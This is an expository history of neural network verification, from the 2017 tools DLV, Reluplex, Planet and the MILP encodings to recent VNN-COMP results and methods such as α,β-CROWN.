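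The certificates can also speed up the search. In the inactive case above, the contradiction did not depend on the phase of the second ReLU, so the verifier can learn the short clause "the first node is active". Planet obtained the same clause through elastic filtering, which required solving more LPs. *PICID* uses proofs to learn such clauses.

Even a correct certificate proves a property only of the network's equations in exact arithmetic. The network that runs on an aircraft or in a car also rounds its results, and may add up its weighted sums in a different order from the one used in verification. Jia and Rinard therefore conclude that a reliable verification system has to allow for rounding in the network as well as in the verifier. Research on this problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). One practical precaution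 is to prove a slightly stronger property than necessary. For example, to show that the running network's output stays below 0.6, one can prove that f stays below 0.55 in exact arithmetic and separately prove that rounding changes the output by at most 0.01.

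## How independent the groups were and how conferences received them

The eight papers share no authors, and each group worked at a different institution. But the later groups had read the earlier groups' preprints, so the author lists alone don't show how much each group worked out independently.

### Separate code, separate networks

The first four groups built their programs on different software and tested them mostly on different networks.

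| Group | Software behind the program | Source of the networks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Z3, called from Python | Keras examples and a downloaded copy of VGG16 | image classification |
| Katz and colleagues | GLPK | an aircraft project that two of the authors worked on | collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft |
| Cheng and colleagues | CPLEX, called from C++ | their own training with ConvNetJS | digits, a game-playing agent, simulated traffic |
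| Ehlers | MiniSat and GLPK | his own training with Caffe | vehicle collisions, digits |

(Keras and ConvNetJS, like Caffe, are software for training neural networks.)

Reluplex has the best-documented independent origin. Neither its networks nor its technique for handling case splits came from DLV. Two of its authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had co-written the 2016 paper on replacing the large collision-avoidance table with neural networks, so the application came from their own research. A third, Clark Barrett, had co-written a 2006 paper on "splitting on demand", which lets the part of an SMT solver that handles arithmetic pass its case splits to the SAT solver. Katz and colleagues used this technique to fit Reluplex into a full SMT solver.

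The groups also had different funders. A British research council grant on mobile autonomy paid for the work at Oxford, and Intel partly funded the work at Stanford.

### Who had read whom

The table shows which earlier papers each of the four groups discussed or cited. For DLV, it uses the revised version of 2017.

| Earlier work | DLV | Reluplex | Cheng's group | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulina and Tacchella, 2010 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
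| Scheibler and colleagues, 2015 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bastani and colleagues, 2016 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DLV, October 2016 | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Reluplex, February 2017 | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Cheng's group, May 2017 | no | no | – | no |
| Planet, May 2017 | no | no | no | – |

All the groups knew the same few forerunners, and those that came after DLV and Reluplex knew both, but they differed in what they took from this earlier work. Katz and colleagues treated DLV as a competitor with a weaker guarantee and used none of its methods. The Oxford group discussed Reluplex at some length in its revised paper but kept DLV's search over grid points.

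Ehlers took more from Reluplex, choosing to compare Planet with Yices and Gurobi because they had done best in the Stanford tests on networks without MaxPool nodes. Those eight queries were weak evidence for the choice, and Yices had solved no more of them than MathSat, though it was much faster. But Ehlers then ran both solvers on 500 queries about his own network, and they again did badly without extra help. The finding that general solvers struggle with these problems is therefore supported by two separate sets of tests, even though the first influenced the design of the second.

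Cheng and colleagues also compared their work with Reluplex, pointing out that their encoding covers arctangent, max-pooling and softmax nodes as well. To test the speed of their encodings, they set aside their own measure of resilience and wrote simpler queries about single inputs, similar to those in the Reluplex and Bastani papers.

Cheng's paper and Planet became public in the same month, and neither mentions the other. Yet both start with interval arithmetic and then solve optimisation problems (MILPs in Cheng's paper, linear programs in Planet) to get better bounds for each node. The two groups seem to have found this remedy separately, but they weren't fully independent, because both had read the Reluplex paper, which already reported that tightening bounds was worth the time it took.

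By the end of 2017, the groups were in direct contact, and Reluplex's developers were passing running times and settings to others.

### What they had in common from the start

Reluplex, Planet and the MILP encodings all rely on the fact that a ReLU network becomes a linear program once every phase is fixed. This follows from the definition of a ReLU, and Pulina and Tacchella had already used piecewise linear approximations, so nobody in 2017 needed to discover it. All three approaches also depend on mature solvers or their algorithms, such as simplex, clause learning, and branch and bound.

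The five MILP papers are the weakest evidence of independent discovery. Big-M constraints are a standard way to express "either this or that" in a MILP, and Cheng and colleagues cite a 2002 review for the method. Katz and colleagues published an encoding that applied it to ReLU networks in February 2017, before any of the five papers appeared. They had used the encoding for their Gurobi test and printed it in an appendix, and Lomuscio and Maganti compared their own with it. Five papers in eight months are about what one would expect given a standard technique, a newly popular problem and a disappointing first attempt that had just been published. The groups' own contributions were the questions they asked (resilience, output ranges, nearest adversarial examples) and their methods for computing better bounds.

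The groups also shared a motive. The papers on DLV, Reluplex and maximum resilience all cite work on adversarial examples and the same 2016 report on a neural network that steers a car directly from camera images. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, an early survey of the field, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) write that the first attempts at rigorous verification date from the early 2000s and were mostly intended for aviation, and that the discovery of adversarial examples in 2014 and 2015 revived the subject. That would explain why several unconnected groups turned to the same problem within months.

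### Claims to have been first

Several of the papers claim some kind of priority, and the claims don't all fit together.

In late 2016, the abstract of the DLV paper described DLV as "the first SMT-based automated verification framework" for multi-layer networks that works directly on the network's code, layer by layer. The May 2017 version calls the framework "novel" instead, which is easier to defend because Pulina and Tacchella had published *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks* in 2012. DLV was the first SMT-based verifier only if the claim includes the rest of the 2016 description.

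Katz and colleagues at Stanford wrote that they had proved properties of networks ten times as large as any verified before, comparing their networks with those of Pulina and Tacchella. But the Oxford group had already run DLV on VGG16, which is far larger than either group's networks. The claim is true only if DLV's results don't count as verification. Katz and colleagues had a reason to exclude those results, because they objected to the gaps between DLV's grid points.

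Cheng and colleagues make the narrower claim that their definition of maximum perturbation bounds and their use of MILP optimisation to compute them are new. This is true relative to the earlier work they cite. The Reluplex paper tested Gurobi only on yes-or-no questions, and the other papers measured robustness at single points or over samples.

The University of Liverpool later made the broadest claim. It submitted the DLV paper by Huang and colleagues to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the British assessment of university research that helps decide how much public funding each university gets. Huang's later projects were based at Liverpool. In its submission, the university wrote that the paper "initiated the study of the safety verification problem for modern deep neural networks". Universities write such statements to impress assessors, which is a reason for caution about the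 claim.

In their survey, Leofante and colleagues instead call Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper the "seminal contribution" that turned verification from a theoretical possibility into a practical one. They aren't neutral either, since Pulina and Tacchella are two of the survey's four authors.

The two accounts can both be true if "modern deep" excludes the small networks verified earlier. Pulina and Tacchella verified networks with a handful of nodes, while DLV was the first of the eight methods to appear and the first to run on large image classifiers. But if verification means a guarantee for every real-valued input in a region, DLV needed extra assumptions to provide it, and Reluplex was the first of the eight to provide it without them.

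### Two conferences

The first four papers all appeared in the proceedings of two conferences on formal verification.

| Paper | Conference | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (DLV) | CAV, Heidelberg, 24–28 July 2017 | 3–29 |
| Katz and colleagues (Reluplex) | CAV, Heidelberg, 24–28 July 2017 | 97–117 |
| Cheng and colleagues | ATVA, Pune, 3–6 October 2017 | 251–268 |
| Ehlers (Planet) | ATVA, Pune, 3–6 October 2017 | 269–286 |

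CAV (Computer Aided Verification) and ATVA (Automated Technology for Verification and Analysis) mostly deal with checking ordinary software and hardware. Each of the four papers was presented at its conference within about nine months of its first public version, so verification specialists accepted the subject quickly.

DLV opens the CAV volume because it was an invited paper. Organisers usually choose invited speakers themselves, so the invitation shows they considered the topic important, but that kind of approval differs from passing competitive review. Neither conference publishes its referees' reports, and there is no public record of what the referees thought of DLV's assumptions or Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic.

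CAV had already published a paper on neural networks in 2010, by Pulina and Tacchella (pages 243 to 257). The 2017 volume had one at the front and a second less than a hundred pages later. At ATVA that October, the papers by Cheng's group and Ehlers appeared one directly after the other, although the two groups had not cited each other in May.

Two of the other MILP papers came out in 2018. Dutta and colleagues presented Sherlock at the NASA Formal Methods Symposium, and Fischetti and Jo published theirs in the journal *Constraints*. The MIT group's revised paper appeared in 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference. Lomuscio and Maganti's paper stayed a preprint, but later researchers regularly cite it with the others.

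Further invitations followed for the Oxford work. The Liverpool entry for the paper by Huang and colleagues lists keynote talks between 2018 and 2020 at ICST (software testing), CONCUR (the theory of concurrent systems), and ESEC/FSE and ASE (both software engineering). None of these is a machine learning conference. According to the entry, the paper also helped win two European research grants and had 104 citations. Whoever writes such an entry naturally chooses favourable evidence, but the talks and grants are matters of record, unlike the claim to have initiated a field.

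There is less evidence of early interest from machine learning researchers. In their revised paper, Huang and colleagues thank Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who had helped to develop FGSM and JSMA, the attacks with which the Oxford group compared DLV, for discussions. The Liverpool entry also cites a blog post by Goodfellow in support of its claim. This shows that prominent researchers on adversarial examples knew about DLV and had talked to its developers, but not that they accepted its guarantee. The Reluplex group had more practical contacts. Katz and colleagues thank people at the US Federal Aviation Administration, Intel and Google for comments and support.

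### The argument between Oxford and Stanford

The most detailed early criticism came from the groups themselves. Katz and colleagues had objected that DLV could miss violations between its grid points. In their revised paper, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex is complete and covers more general properties, but object that it handles only ReLUs, that it may not scale, and that the benefits of treating the input as continuous are "not yet clear".

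They contrasted the 300 ReLUs in the Stanford experiments with 630,016 in their own MNIST network. The larger number seems to be a miscount. The network comes from a public Keras example and has 21,632 and 18,432 ReLUs in its two convolutional layers and 128 in a fully connected layer, for a total of 40,192. Adding the 40,064 convolutional ReLUs to the fully connected layer's 589,952 weights and biases gives exactly 630,016.

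The objection still holds after the correction, because 40,192 is 134 times as many as 300. Katz and colleagues could not have verified such a network in 2017, and they named scalability as the first thing they wanted to improve. But the number of ReLUs turned out to be a poor predictor of which networks exact methods could verify. The MIT group later verified images on an MNIST network with more ReLUs than the Oxford one, after robust training had left few of the network's ReLUs undecided near each image. The Oxford group was therefore right about the 2017 version of Reluplex but too pessimistic about encoding whole networks.

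Huang and colleagues base their remark about continuous inputs on a paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, which argues that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues don't explain the connection, but the reasoning seems to be that if the scores of two classes are exactly linear across a small box, the gap between them is smallest at one of the corners. If the original class scores higher at every corner, it scores higher everywhere inside, so a grid search that checks all the corners would miss no adversarial examples.

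This would be a good reply if networks were linear between the grid points, but a ReLU network is linear only until some node changes phase. That is why steps of 0.2 missed the peak between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6 in the running example. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that linearity is sufficient for adversarial examples to exist, which leaves open whether others arise where the slope changes. The reply gives a reason to expect few hidden violations, but it can't rule them out, and ruling them out was the point of Stanford's objection.

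Other researchers also worried about scale. Leofante and colleagues noted that one can apply automated reasoning tools to a network "out of the box", but that the difficulty then lies in the computation required and in handling networks of a relevant size. Cheng and colleagues called their work "only a first tiny step" towards the full potential of formal verification for neural networks.

### Is local robustness worth proving?

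A second criticism concerns the property itself, so a faster verifier would not answer it. Local robustness became the standard requirement for image classifiers mainly because it is easy to write down. It only requires that pictures close to a given one get the same label, whereas nobody can state formally what makes a picture a picture of a dog.

DLV's result applies only to a single image, a weakness that Cheng and colleagues criticized. They contrasted it with their own measure, which is a property of the whole network. They also objected to Bastani and colleagues measuring robustness on a sample of inputs, because a sample gives no guarantee about the rest. However, the measure Cheng and colleagues proposed leaves out inputs that the network classifies with little confidence.

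Another problem is how large the neighbourhood should be, and the Oxford group had no precise answer. Katz and colleagues expected robustness to vary between inputs and concluded that each input would need its own acceptable threshold, but they didn't say how to set it. Without such a threshold, it is hard to know whether a proof for δ = 0.025 is reassuring.

Distance is also a crude measure of what people notice. If a picture with a sharp black-and-white edge moves sideways by one pixel, pixels along the edge switch between black and white. The picture looks the same, but it is as far from the original as possible when distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds don't generally cover transformations such as scaling or rotation, and called for other measures of resilience.

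Ehlers gave the most direct defence of checking limited properties. He considered it unrealistic to show that a neural network is correct in all cases, as classical verification tries to do, because no complete specification exists. Engineers can instead build a safety case by describing conditions under which a certain output is required, such as a model of what an obstacle can look like to a self-driving car, and checking the network under all of them. Such a check helps with certification, and engineers learn something useful from a failure. On this view, local robustness is one simple safety case, and a verifier should accept others too.

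Cheng and colleagues proposed using a network's maximum resilience, Φ, as a contract between the people who design the network and the people who choose the sensors. The network tolerates a total error below Φ, and the sensors have to stay within that limit. Their 15-node game-playing network has 27 inputs, and Φ is 1.27 for one of its outputs at α = 1.7. If the error were the same on every input, each sensor reading could be off by just under 0.047. Because of how resilience is defined, the network could still choose a different action even when the error is within the limit.

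The aircraft networks largely avoid these difficulties because their five inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can state requirements about them directly. Those requirements can still be wrong, as property 2 in the Stanford tests was.

Cheng and colleagues raised another difficulty, which applies to every property and every verifier of the period. These methods all analyse a trained network with fixed weights, but developers usually keep training a real network while it is in use. Each time the weights change, the old proof no longer applies, and somebody has to run the verifier again.

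## What later verifiers took from the 2017 tools

One way to test whether the 2017 tools founded a field is to look at what the developers of later verifiers reused. Many of these developers enter the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose annual reports describe each tool and cite the work behind it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) cites the papers on only two of the eight methods, Reluplex and the MIT group's MILP verifier, along with the comparison by Bunel and colleagues. It doesn't cite the papers on DLV or Planet, or the other four MILP papers. But citations understate Planet's influence, because its relaxation reached later verifiers through other people's work.

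### The ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark

The most visible legacy of the 2017 tools is a set of test problems. The competition still uses the ten properties from the Reluplex paper. It checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 collision-avoidance networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 queries in total. The table compares the results with those of Bunel's group, who used a slightly different set of 188 queries.

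| Test | Verifier | Hardware | Limit per query | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunel's group | Reluplex | one processor core, 20 GB of memory | 2 hours | 149 of 188 |
| Bunel's group | BaBSB | the same | 2 hours | 185 of 188, all within one hour |
| VNN-COMP 2026 | nnenum | 64 virtual processors, 256 GB, no GPU | 116 seconds | 183 of 186, and one wrong answer |
| VNN-COMP 2026 | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck | 32 virtual processors, 128 GB, one A10G GPU | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |

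Judging by their order, the first 45 queries in the 2026 results check property 1 on each of the 45 networks. Reluplex had proved this property on 41 of them, in 2.7 hours on average. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, proved it on all 45 in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each, excluding startup time, which is several thousand times faster. Reluplex had also run out of time on property 7. Six of the thirteen tools found a counterexample for the query in that position, which shows that the property is false. α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find one.

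nnenum's advantage over Reluplex must come largely from a better algorithm and only partly from faster hardware. If nnenum had kept all 64 processors busy for the full 116 seconds, it would have used about two processor-hours, roughly what Reluplex had in Bunel's test, and it usually finished much sooner. It also solves its linear programs with GLPK, the package that Reluplex and Planet used. Its algorithm computes the sets of values that each layer can produce and makes them more precise only where necessary.

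Now that several tools solve every query, the original benchmark no longer separates the best ones. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen therefore wrote ReluSplitter, which turns a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It replaces nodes whose phase is fixed with nodes whose phase is open. For example, if a node is always active, its output c equals

t + ReLU(c − t) − ReLU(t − c)

for any constant t. If t lies inside the range of c, both new ReLUs can change phase, although the network computes the same function as before. The 2026 competition included 120 queries from ReluSplitter's benchmark, some of them based on the ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, and PyRAT solved 94.

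Edoardo Manino used constructions similar to those in the Reluplex paper's NP-completeness proof to turn 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into test networks for verifiers. Because the correct answers are known, these networks can expose false proofs as well as slow solvers. One simple verifier gave 14 wrong answers on them in 2026.

### Cheaper shapes around the triangle

Planet's relaxation was too slow for large networks because every node bound required a linear program. In *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) sped this up by using linear programs only where they help most. Their tool, RefineZono, starts with a zonotope, in which each node's value is a weighted sum of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. It can then compute the next layer's weighted sums exactly, without a solver.

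For an undecided ReLU, the zonotope encloses Planet's triangle in a parallelogram. The parallelogram has area −l·u, twice that of the triangle, and includes negative outputs, which no ReLU can produce. To recover some of the lost precision, RefineZono computes node bounds in the early layers by solving MILPs with the MIT group's encoding. In later layers, where MILPs take too long, it solves linear programs with Planet's triangles.

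In a small example from the paper, the task is to prove that one output is always larger than another. Zonotopes alone give a lower bound of 1.65 for the first output and an upper bound of 3.6 for the second, which is inconclusive. Refinement raises the lower bound to 3.25 and lowers the upper bound to 3, which proves the property. On a network with nine layers of 200 nodes, RefineZono took 14 minutes to verify images on which the MIT verifier didn't finish within several days.

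### Bounds without a linear program

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, goes further and uses no linear programs. It keeps the upper side of each triangle but replaces the two lower sides with a single line, h ≥ αc, where α is between 0 and 1 inclusive. Setting α to 0 gives the flat lower side, and 1 gives the sloping lower side.

In the running example, the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. An upper limit on y needs an upper line for h₁ and a lower line for h₂:

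y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so over [−1, 1] its maximum is at one of the two ends.

| α | Upper line for y | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x + 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.5x | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 − 1.5x | 3 |

A poor choice of α gives a worse limit than interval arithmetic, but α = 0.25 gives 0.75, the same limit Planet computed with a linear program. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so a program can adjust α in small steps, as in training a network, and stop at any point. This improved version is called α-CROWN. In a deep network, it works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's nodes with lines until only the inputs remain. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly.

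### Splitting many cases at once

In the example, no choice of α brings the limit below 0.75, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases to prove that f stays below 0.6.

If the verifier splits on the first ReLU, the inactive case gives y ≤ −2α(x − 0.5), a bound of 0 when α = 0. The active case gives y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5), a bound of 0.5 when α = 0.5. Planet needed two linear programs to rule out the same two cases.

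Sometimes the verifier also has to use the condition that defines a case. Suppose it splits on the second ReLU and looks at the inactive case. Then h₂ = 0 and y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which reaches 1 at x = 1. But the second ReLU is inactive only if x ≤ 0.5. A linear program would include this condition automatically. β-CROWN, published in 2021, adds it with a multiplier β, which can be any number from 0 upwards. Since 0.5 − x is never negative in this case,

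y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 + β(0.5 − x).

With β = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the limit falls from 1 to 0.75. The verifier adjusts β together with α.

Every case requires the same matrix operations with different numbers, so a GPU can process many cases in one batch. This made it practical to verify much larger networks. By comparison, BaBSB's linear programs took about 1.8 seconds per case on the small ACAS Xu networks.

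The leading verifier of this type is α,β-CROWN. Its developers, in their account to Ladner and colleagues, cite Bunel's group for branch and bound and the MIT group for the MILP encoding they use on smaller networks. They also add cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds. The search and the exact encoding therefore have a documented link to the 2017 work, while the fast bounds began with CROWN in 2018.

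The competition has also shown that what such bounds can prove without splitting depends heavily on the networks and the properties. In 2026, Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic verifier called SuperSimple. It looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. On the ACAS Xu queries, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them. On networks that detect malware, it proved 120 of 121.

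### Training networks that are easier to verify

Researchers also used fast bounds during training. Wong and Kolter's fast bounding method made it possible to train a network to keep its proven bounds tight. Many later methods use interval arithmetic instead, despite its loose bounds, because training can produce a network for which they are tight enough.

Verification can still be the bottleneck for image classifiers trained this way. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six recent ones, using 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, about 5%, but on 14% of the queries for one network. That network classified 85.37% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60.28% as both correct and robust. If all the timed-out images were robust, the certified figure would rise to about 75%, so timeouts can make a training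 method look much less effective than it is.

### Marabou and the return of clause learning

Reluplex's direct successor is Marabou. The 2019 paper that presented Marabou has thirteen authors, including all five from the Reluplex paper. Marabou's developers described version 2.0 in 2024 and also worked on dividing a query among several processors.

Marabou isn't among the ranked tools in the 2025 or 2026 competition, but its team contributed a benchmark that joins a digit classifier to a second network that produces slanted versions of a given digit. The verifier must determine whether the classifier recognises all of them. Recent papers on Marabou mostly cover shortening its proof certificates or reusing information from one query in the next, so the Reluplex line now seems to matter more for checkable proofs than for speed.

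NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, resembles Planet, which combined SAT search with a relaxation. NeuralSAT learns clauses from conflicts and uses bounds on the network to detect impossible cases. The similarity alone doesn't prove that it derives from Planet, because its developers credit SMT solvers such as Z3, whose basic design Ehlers had also drawn on. NeuralSAT finished second in 2025 and fourth in 2026.

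### A yearly competition

VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, began in 2020 according to its reports, or in 2019 according to its website. Since 2021, it has required all networks to be in ONNX, a general file format for neural networks. The properties to be verified are written in VNN-LIB, a format whose first version was a subset of the standard language for SMT solvers. As in the 2017 papers, each file describes a violation of the property. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can also describe properties that involve more than one network.

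The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an unanswered query scores 0. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 and the others a proportional score. The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so scores from the two years are not directly comparable. The table combines the main-track results from Ladner and colleagues with those from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

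| Tool | Score in 2025 | Wrong answers in 2025 | Score in 2026 | Wrong answers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 1,055.5 | 1 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 489.3 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 450.8 | 2 |

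(Answers that reported a violation without a valid counterexample also count as wrong. Five other tools took part in 2026.)

α,β-CROWN has now won six times in a row. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported the fourth win, and the team won again in 2025 and 2026. Both competition reports observe that the best tools use branch and bound with fast bounds computed on a GPU. But a high ranking doesn't mean that a tool solves everything the others can. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the top verifiers complement one another, for example because nnenum solved many queries in 2022 that a similarly strong competitor missed, and vice versa.

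The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the methods described here, including MILP, zonotopes and adjustable lines, and gave no wrong answers in the main track. It shows how much of the field's knowledge is now available for reuse, though Bak's experience probably helped too, since he had earlier developed nnenum. (He is also one of the competition's organisers.)

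The networks in 2026 ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG16, on which DLV had searched for class changes in 2016. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 properties, for which the permitted changes affected anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

### How the competition decides who is right

For most queries, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore earn full points if no tool finds the violation.

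On the benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, for example, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, and the organisers accepted them all. α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most queries for which they could find counterexamples, so the benchmark offers little chance of catching a false proof. ACT may have had much better bounds for these networks, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its result needs an independent check.

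The α,β-CROWN team designed another benchmark to catch false proofs, by training networks to have counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN made its only mistake of 2026 on this benchmark.

Rounding causes further disputes. In 2025, the organisers noticed that the same input could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing an error of one millionth. With this allowance, SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437 and NNV's from 0 to 19. The allowance slightly changed the property being checked, so a property that held exactly could now fail.

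In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but its answer couldn't be used to penalise another tool that had reported a proof. The organisers hope eventually to require certificates for proofs as well.

### What dropped out

DLV's layer-by-layer search over grid points has no clear successor among the tools in the competition. Tools such as nnenum and NNV also work through a network layer by layer, but they compute sets containing every possible value instead of testing selected points.

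By 2019, Singh and colleagues had separated DLV from the exact methods. They list Reluplex, Planet and the MILP methods of Cheng, Lomuscio, Dutta, Fischetti and their co-authors as complete verifiers, and place DLV among the incomplete ones, under "search space discretization". They describe incomplete verifiers as sound, but DLV is sound only under its extra assumptions.

The closest tool to DLV in the competition is SobolBox, although there is no sign that one came from the other. SobolBox spreads test points evenly over the input region, then searches around the most promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report a proof, though its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, it reported 115 correct "proofs" without a mistake. Sampling can therefore be a good guide to the answer, but the 55 wrong answers in 2025 show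 that it can't replace a proof.

Three other parts of the 2017 tools do not appear in any of the descriptions of the thirteen tools in 2026: Reluplex's repairs of individual ReLUs, Planet's elastic filtering, and maximum resilience, which Cheng's group proposed as a measure of a whole network.

### Other candidates for the beginning

If a field begins with its first working method, the best candidate here is the 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella. The first four groups of 2016 and 2017 all cited it. The case is weaker because later verifiers didn't use its networks or develop its algorithm, and only a few tools followed it before 2016. The 2026 competition report doesn't cite the 2010 paper, but it does cite a 2023 paper on the VNN-LIB file format that Pulina and Tacchella wrote with two colleagues. They therefore helped to shape the current field, but the evidence is much clearer in its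 file format than in its algorithms.

A second account starts with the convex relaxations and abstract interpretation of late 2017 and 2018. Abstract interpretation analyses programs by tracking sets, such as zonotopes, that contain all the programs' possible values. This account explains the recent gains in speed well. The bounds in α,β-CROWN derive from CROWN, while PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes.

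This is less convincing as an account of the whole field, because these bounds are not enough by themselves. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 544 properties in the main track in 2026, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap is due to networks that SuperSimple couldn't handle, but on ACAS Xu, which it could, more than half of the proofs still depended on splitting. The case for the 2017 tools rests on this need for exact search, although branch and bound is much older than any neural network verifier. It would be stronger if the 2017 solvers could handle today's networks on faster computers, but Planet's difficulties with LeNet make that unlikely.

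The third candidate is the competition, which gave developers common files, rules and hardware. It would be supported if researchers had been unable to compare their tools before 2020, or if it had led to many more tools. The number of ranked tools did rise from seven in 2025 to thirteen in 2026, but one year's increase is weak evidence that the competition was the cause. And Bunel's group had already compared several verifiers on the same ACAS Xu queries in 2017, using networks and programs that the Reluplex team had made public.
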